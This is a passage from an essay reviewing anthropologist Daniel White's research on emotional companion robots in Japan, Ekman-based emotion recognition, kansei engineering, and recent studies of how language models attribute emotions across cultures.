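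White extended the method beyond robots in *Affect as Cultural Critique* (University of Toronto Press, March 2026), which he edited with Andrea De Antoni and Hokkaido University professor Emma Cook. In it, De Antoni writes about how people in Italy tell illness from demonic possession, Cook writes about play in Japanese food-allergy campaigns, and Elena Knox writes about a robot's homecoming. The editors ask whether the best response to a puzzle that arises in fieldwork might be to cultivate a feeling instead of formulating an answer. They look for such responses mainly outside universities and outside the West. Gray reports that White calls this "reparative" critique because it assembles possibilities, whereas "paranoid" critique takes claims apart.

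A month later the critical theorist Lisa Downing published *Against Affect* (2026), which challenges the habit of putting feeling before reason in the humanities and considers whether it harms the people whom Western thought has long excluded from reason. Her subject is broader than anthropology, but the worry applies to a volume that turns to non-Western people for feelings and to Western theorists for the problems. Ōi is White's best defence, because he reads Durkheim, Bergson and books on quantum physics, and he gave reasons for trusting feeling. But those reasons are a theory that readers can dispute without feeling anything themselves.

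### Overlooked users and lonely owners

De Togni (2024), in *Staging the Robot*, found that users had very little influence, whereas the idea that makers and users train each other implies that they have a good deal. She spent fourteen months in 2022 and 2023 with robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain and interviewed sixty engineers and twenty users. Japanese officials, companies and academics were promoting care robots as safe and almost ready, while engineers worried that the machines would break or hurt someone. Hardly any laboratory invited users to help with design. When she asked about involving users in this way, one Japanese engineer burst out laughing and told her she would find nothing like that in Japan.

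Drawing on *Administering Affect*, De Togni writes that the people promoting care robots, like those who promoted pop culture, are mostly older men, and that they often give the robots reassuring female voices. Other research also suggests a gap between how care robots are promoted and how they are used. In *Touch Future x ROBOT*, Berthin describes friction between Japanese robot researchers, who look for technical solutions, and disabled activists campaigning for independent living. Paro, a robot seal, is one of the best-known care robots, but according to *Feeling Machines*, its inventor said that only a few Japanese nursing homes used it regularly.

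Many of De Togni's robots were prototypes for lifting, folding clothes or monitoring patients. Companies sell LOVOT and Qoobo directly to the public and have to please their buyers. This gives White and Katsuno better grounds for seeing influence in both directions, although recording how long a woman holds a robot is very different from asking her what she needs.

De Togni also mentions older critics, including the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who saw robotic care as cold or as a rival to human care. A more specific worry is that a robot may comfort lonely people only by deceiving them into believing that it cares about them. White and Katsuno's main answer is that the users they met were not fooled. Ōi understood that AIBO was a simulation, and Hikari and Kaori knew that Qoobo was a machine. White and Katsuno argue that critics who see only manipulation ignore how thoughtful people's pleasure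 in robots can be.

This is convincing for a priest and two students, but less so for people with dementia. Paro's inventor promotes the robot seal as a therapy for them, yet they may not be able to keep in mind that it is a machine. Owners can also be harmed without being deceived. White and Katsuno accept this, warning that companies could turn care against consumers by collecting data about their feelings. In *Haptic Creatures* they add that companies profit from an owner's growing attachment by charging a monthly fee.

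Owners who grow attached to a robot also depend on its maker's plans. Sony announced in June 2026 that it would stop selling aibo in Japan once stocks ran out, though it will continue repairs and sales in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). Sharp, Casio and Yukai Engineering, which makes Qoobo, have released new companions, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026). Owners of the first AIBO could keep it going with parts from other dogs, but no repair shop can replace Sony's servers, where a Sony manager has said the new aibo's "essence" lives.

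## What White argues about emotion in AI

Before Sony's engineers could give the first AIBO emotions, they had to decide what an emotion is, and they chose Ekman's theory of a few basic emotions with universal facial expressions. White is most interested in choices of this kind. According to Simon Fraser University's announcement of an online lecture, *The Automaton of Affect in Japanese Robotics* (2023), he asked what happens to the culturally specific side of a feeling when someone turns it into a theory, builds the theory into a machine, and uses the machine to collect data about people. His fullest answer is in White and Katsuno's *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022).

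### Why engineers chose Ekman

A programmer can't code a vague theory of emotion. A psychologist who believes that a person's anger depends on what they think an insult meant, who overheard it and how their family dealt with quarrels may well be right, but this gives the programmer nothing to measure. White and Katsuno quote two computer scientists, Ruth Aylett and Ana Paiva, who admitted in 2012 that when their colleagues borrow theories from psychology, they "tend to favour those that are already sufficiently specific".

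Ekman's theory had only six basic emotions and came with a method for reading faces. In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into small movements called action units, such as raising the cheeks or pulling up the corners of the lips. The manual's second edition has more than 500 pages, with exercises for learning to spot each movement. Software can follow the same procedure by finding the movements in a video frame and looking up which emotion the combination indicates. Raised cheeks and lip corners, for example, count as happiness. That interpretation comes from Ekman's theory, because the coding system only describes movements.

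Companies also had a commercial reason to like the theory, since they could sell one universal model of emotion everywhere. The theory reached Japan early. In 1994, Kobayashi Hiroshi and colleagues built a robot face that displayed the six basic emotions, and Ekman's model later inspired the software of Pepper, Palro and AIBO.

Aylett and Paiva know their field, so their remark is good evidence that engineers prefer theories they can code. It doesn't show that engineers chose Ekman's theory for that reason. Ekman had been studying expressions for decades, and many engineers may simply have thought he was right. White and Katsuno describe no team that dropped a subtler theory because it was too hard to program, which would be the most direct evidence for their explanation.

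### What a camera can see

Companies have built many products that seem to read feelings. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard's company Empatica makes a wristband that estimates anxiety from the wearer's heart rate and skin conductance and can help detect epileptic seizures. Affectiva, which also came out of Picard's laboratory, sells software that records viewers' expressions as they watch advertisements. After the attacks of September 2001, security staff at American airports looked for suspicious expressions. A system called iBorderCtrl, tested at European Union borders, used an on-screen avatar to question travellers and looked for signs of lying in their "micro-gestures".

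White and Katsuno object that all these devices record only visible or measurable signs of a feeling. They draw on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that an expression is not a reliable guide to an emotion. People scowl when they are concentrating, and a furious shop assistant may smile at a customer. Software could therefore detect every scowl correctly and still be wrong about who is angry. White and Katsuno also cite a 2021 study by Barrett and others in which professional actors varied in how they portrayed emotional states instead of using stereotyped expressions, even though actors are trying to make a feeling visible.

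White seems to have been thinking about the same problem at a London School of Economics workshop in December 2020. Zidaru-Bărbulescu (2021), in *Dialogues on Artificial Intelligence*, lists his paper as "The robot's wink". The title probably alludes to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who noted that a wink and a twitch look identical on film, although only the wink is a message.

Barrett's objection is much more damaging to some of these products than to others. A doctor can check whether the wearer of a wristband had a seizure, but nobody can check in the same way whether a traveller felt guilty. A traveller whom the software wrongly marks as a liar also has far more to lose than an advertiser who misjudges an audience. White and Katsuno call the security uses the most controversial, but don't distinguish between the cases any further.

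### Kansei engineering and the "emotional robot"

In 1995 Picard, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a field called affective computing. She wanted computers that could recognise emotions, express them and perhaps even "have" them. English-language histories of emotional machines often start with her, but a Japanese team had set out similar aims in a 1985 report. It defined an emotional robot as one that can read human emotions, has emotions of its own and fulfils people's emotional desires. NAMCO, the company that made *Pac-Man*, sponsored the work, and the team included specialists in environmental science, mental health, animal behaviour and the philosophy of science.

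White and Katsuno think the last of these aims was the important difference from Picard. An engineer can test whether a robot expresses sadness by asking people to identify its expression. But to find out whether it fulfils somebody's emotional desires, the engineer has to learn what that person wants and whether they feel better afterwards. The users' responses then become part of the design. This is a lot to draw from one phrase in one report, especially since the games company that paid for the report had good reason to care what customers wanted. But the report does show that an engineer could try to build an emotional machine without making emotion recognition the main goal.

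Kansei engineering is a larger example. Nagamachi Mitsuo of Hiroshima University started a programme in "emotional engineering" in 1970 and renamed it "kansei engineering" in 1988. *Kansei* roughly means "sensibility". He defined kansei engineering as translating a consumer's feelings about a product into elements of its design. Its supporters thought that designing for a standard human body no longer satisfied customers, whose tastes differed. A kansei engineer who wants a car seat to feel snug might ask people to try seats of various shapes and firmness, then work out which features make them say "snug". The engineer doesn't have to know what snugness is, or whether it shows in a driver's face.

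Barrett's objection therefore applies less to kansei engineering. If the engineer is wrong, people can say they don't like the seat, but someone may never learn that an emotion-recognition system has attributed to them a feeling they didn't have.

LOVOT, the furry robot on wheels, won a 2019 design award from the Japan Society of Kansei Engineering. Its warmth, soft fur and a nose that vibrates when pressed are typical of the kansei approach. Staff told White and Katsuno that the company had not yet switched on the camera's ability to recognise facial expressions, yet people were already growing fond of the robot.

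White and Katsuno (2023) make a similar point in *Modelling emotion, perfecting heart* about Mindar, the preaching android in Kyoto. They call it a "technology of affect" because its makers designed it to act on visitors' feelings. They argue that such machines can loosen the associations people have picked up from popular images of robots. On this account, a robot can change how people feel about machines even if its own emotions are only a performance, so critics should examine more than the accuracy of emotion recognition.

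### Why not East and West?

Some of the kansei researchers White and Katsuno met believed, roughly, that Western engineers measure emotion while Japanese engineers understand it. They contrasted Japanese attention to the heart, or *kokoro*, with Western rationality, and thought their own approach especially valuable in an environmental crisis. Government agencies and research institutes have also promoted kansei as a distinctively Japanese approach to design, much as officials promoted manga and anime as expressions of the nation.

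The history doesn't support the contrast. Japanese scholars originally used *kansei* to translate the English "sensibility" and the German *Sinnlichkeit*, which they knew mainly from Kant. In 1991 Japan began a national project to measure human sensory experience, and studies from that period tracked stress through skin temperature and hormones in saliva, much as affective-computing researchers do. Some of the best-known Japanese robots use an American psychologist's theory. The decision to leave "kansei" untranslated in English upset some Japanese academics, who thought it made their country look exotic.

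White and Katsuno cite the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who argued in 1991 that the idea of "culture" tends to separate groups of people and rank them. They want researchers to keep the word but use it for differences within countries and laboratories as well as between them, and to ask whose theory of emotion a product contains. They also ask developers to allow for cultural diversity in their designs.

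This is good advice for critics, but it gives engineers little practical guidance. A company could build a separate emotion model for each country, but that would bring back the national stereotypes White and Katsuno reject. It could instead fit a model to each user, but it would then need to collect far more intimate data, a practice White and Katsuno have warned about. Zidaru-Bărbulescu credits White with starting to write practical guidelines for engineers but doesn't describe them, so it is hard to tell how White would choose between the two designs.

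Katsuno and White also discuss the politics of these comparisons in "Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan", a chapter in *Imagining AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. They and five co-authors wrote another chapter, "The Meanings of AI" (2023), which compares what the term means across cultures.

### Robots, Buddhists and the uses of diversity

By 2022 the robot company Groove X was advertising a new version of LOVOT as expressing "the diversity and complexity of life". Its founder, Hayashi Kaname, had already told an industry audience that diversity might one day erase the border between living and nonliving things. "Ultimate diversity leads to peace," he said. White discusses the campaign in a September 2023 essay for Anthropology News, along with the views of Inatani Tatsuhiko, a legal scholar who thinks people should first decide how they want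 to live with machines and then assign legal responsibilities accordingly.

White doubts that everybody would benefit from this kind of diversity. Japan has restrictive immigration policies, and other ethnographers have argued that some government schemes for care robots give robots more rights than potential care workers from Southeast Asia. White also cites James Wright, who studied Pepper in a Japanese care home and found that staff still had to operate it. Wright concluded that care robots displace skills and human contact more than they replace workers. White ends by suggesting that hopeful visions of a society with robots partly "trade on discounted visions of human diversity".

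The evidence here is mostly about care robots, and White does not show that affection for a LOVOT makes anyone less willing to accept a migrant. The essay raises a more serious problem for his own advice to developers, because a company can evidently adopt the vocabulary of diversity without changing which people it serves. Hayashi was familiar with criticism of AI's racial and social biases, and he responded by counting robots among those who deserve inclusion.

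White's project on Buddhism comes closer to what he and Katsuno asked of developers. *Technically Well*, the Wenner-Gren Foundation's summary of the work behind his 2021 fellowship, describes his study of AI engineers and Buddhist contemplatives in Japan who are designing models of emotional wellbeing together. They hope to influence digital health products such as wearable devices and companion robots. The collaborations began because digital health researchers thought the government's investments in "human-centred" AI relied on too narrow an idea of human emotion, taken largely from Western philosophy and psychology.

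The summary contrasts Western psychology with "non-Western contemplative traditions", which is close to the opposition that White and Katsuno had criticised, though a short grant description may exaggerate the contrast. The larger difficulty is that a Buddhist idea of wellbeing must be made specific enough to code. If the device is a wristband, somebody has to decide which pulse or breathing rate counts as calm, and the parts of Buddhist practice that are easiest to measure are probably the most likely to be included. White's account of why Ekman's theory spread predicts this, and the project would be a good test of that account if White recorded what the contemplatives proposed and what the engineers left out.

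The foundation also announced two books, *Model Emotion*, about robots and intimacy in Japan, and *Technically Well*, about Buddhism and emotional health. Neither seems to have come out. White's biography for a March 2026 talk at the Oxford Internet Institute lists *Administering Affect* and *Affect as Cultural Critique* but not these two.

In the Oxford talk, White drew on fieldwork with affective-computing scientists in Britain as well as roboticists in Japan. The British fieldwork was a useful addition because the 2022 article had described affective computing mainly from the field's publications. He asked what engineers and anthropologists could learn from each other's ways of modelling emotion, and played on two senses of "model". Engineers who represent how people feel about robots also have to decide what a good emotional relationship with a robot would be. Anthropologists make models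 too, including White's own distinction between affect and emotion, so the talk treated the two professions more equally than the 2022 article had.

White's known public views on AI concern emotional AI and culture, rather than alignment, catastrophic risk or detailed proposals for regulation.

### Do language models escape the argument?

White and Katsuno were writing about systems in which engineers choose a theory of emotion and then program it. Large language models learn from text, so nobody has to give them Ekman's list. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who identified 171 "emotion vectors" in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to different emotions and influence its behaviour. They vary mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. The work shows that a model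 can represent many more than six emotions without an engineer choosing a theory first, though it is not evidence that Claude feels anything. The first step of White and Katsuno's argument therefore doesn't apply to such models.

Their worry about cultural difference still applies. In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) gave six language models 5,250 short accounts of emotional events that students in 15 countries had written in the 1990s. The models had to name the emotion in each account while playing a person from one of the countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time for accounts from Austria and Malawi, but only 62% of the time for those from China. Playing a Chinese person raised its score on the Chinese accounts only to 67%.

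Turdubaeva and Lee link such gaps to mostly Western training data, but in their results GPT-4o did better on accounts from Malawi, Honduras and India than on those from the United States, and no better on Swedish accounts than on Zambian ones. This supports White and Katsuno's warning against comparing East with West. Some of the differences may come from translation, since the models saw every account in English, and newer models may do better.

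The models also had to choose from seven emotions, a list that Turdubaeva and Lee trace to Ekman. One account read, "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". Its writer could easily have been angry, sad and guilty at once, but only one answer counted as correct. The models often confused guilt with shame, and some labelled too many events as sadness. The test used Ekman's categories again for much the same reason that engineers first chose them, which was that the researchers needed something they could score.

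A second study, *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), included Japanese material. It tested 17 models and found that they consistently favoured high-arousal emotions, such as excitement, over quieter ones. On the Japanese material, Google's Gemma 3 was right about 44% of the time with English prompts but only 30% with Japanese ones, which was worse than with Arabic prompts. A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot that speaks a customer's language will also identify the customer's feelings correctly.

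The preference for strong emotions may be a Western bias. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) cites research finding that Western cultures tend to value excitement, while East Asian cultures tend to value calm. A simpler explanation may be that people everywhere write more about being thrilled or furious than about being calm.

Developers can reduce some of these errors. *ArtECulture* (2026) tested how well models predict the emotions that people from different cultures feel when they look at images. The models were most accurate for the English-speaking culture, whichever language the prompt was in. They improved when the researchers gave them a store of cultural knowledge, and improved much more with further training. This is one practical way to build cultural diversity into a machine. But it relies on what members of a culture usually feel, so the model may misjudge a Japanese user whose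 reaction to a picture is unusual in Japan.
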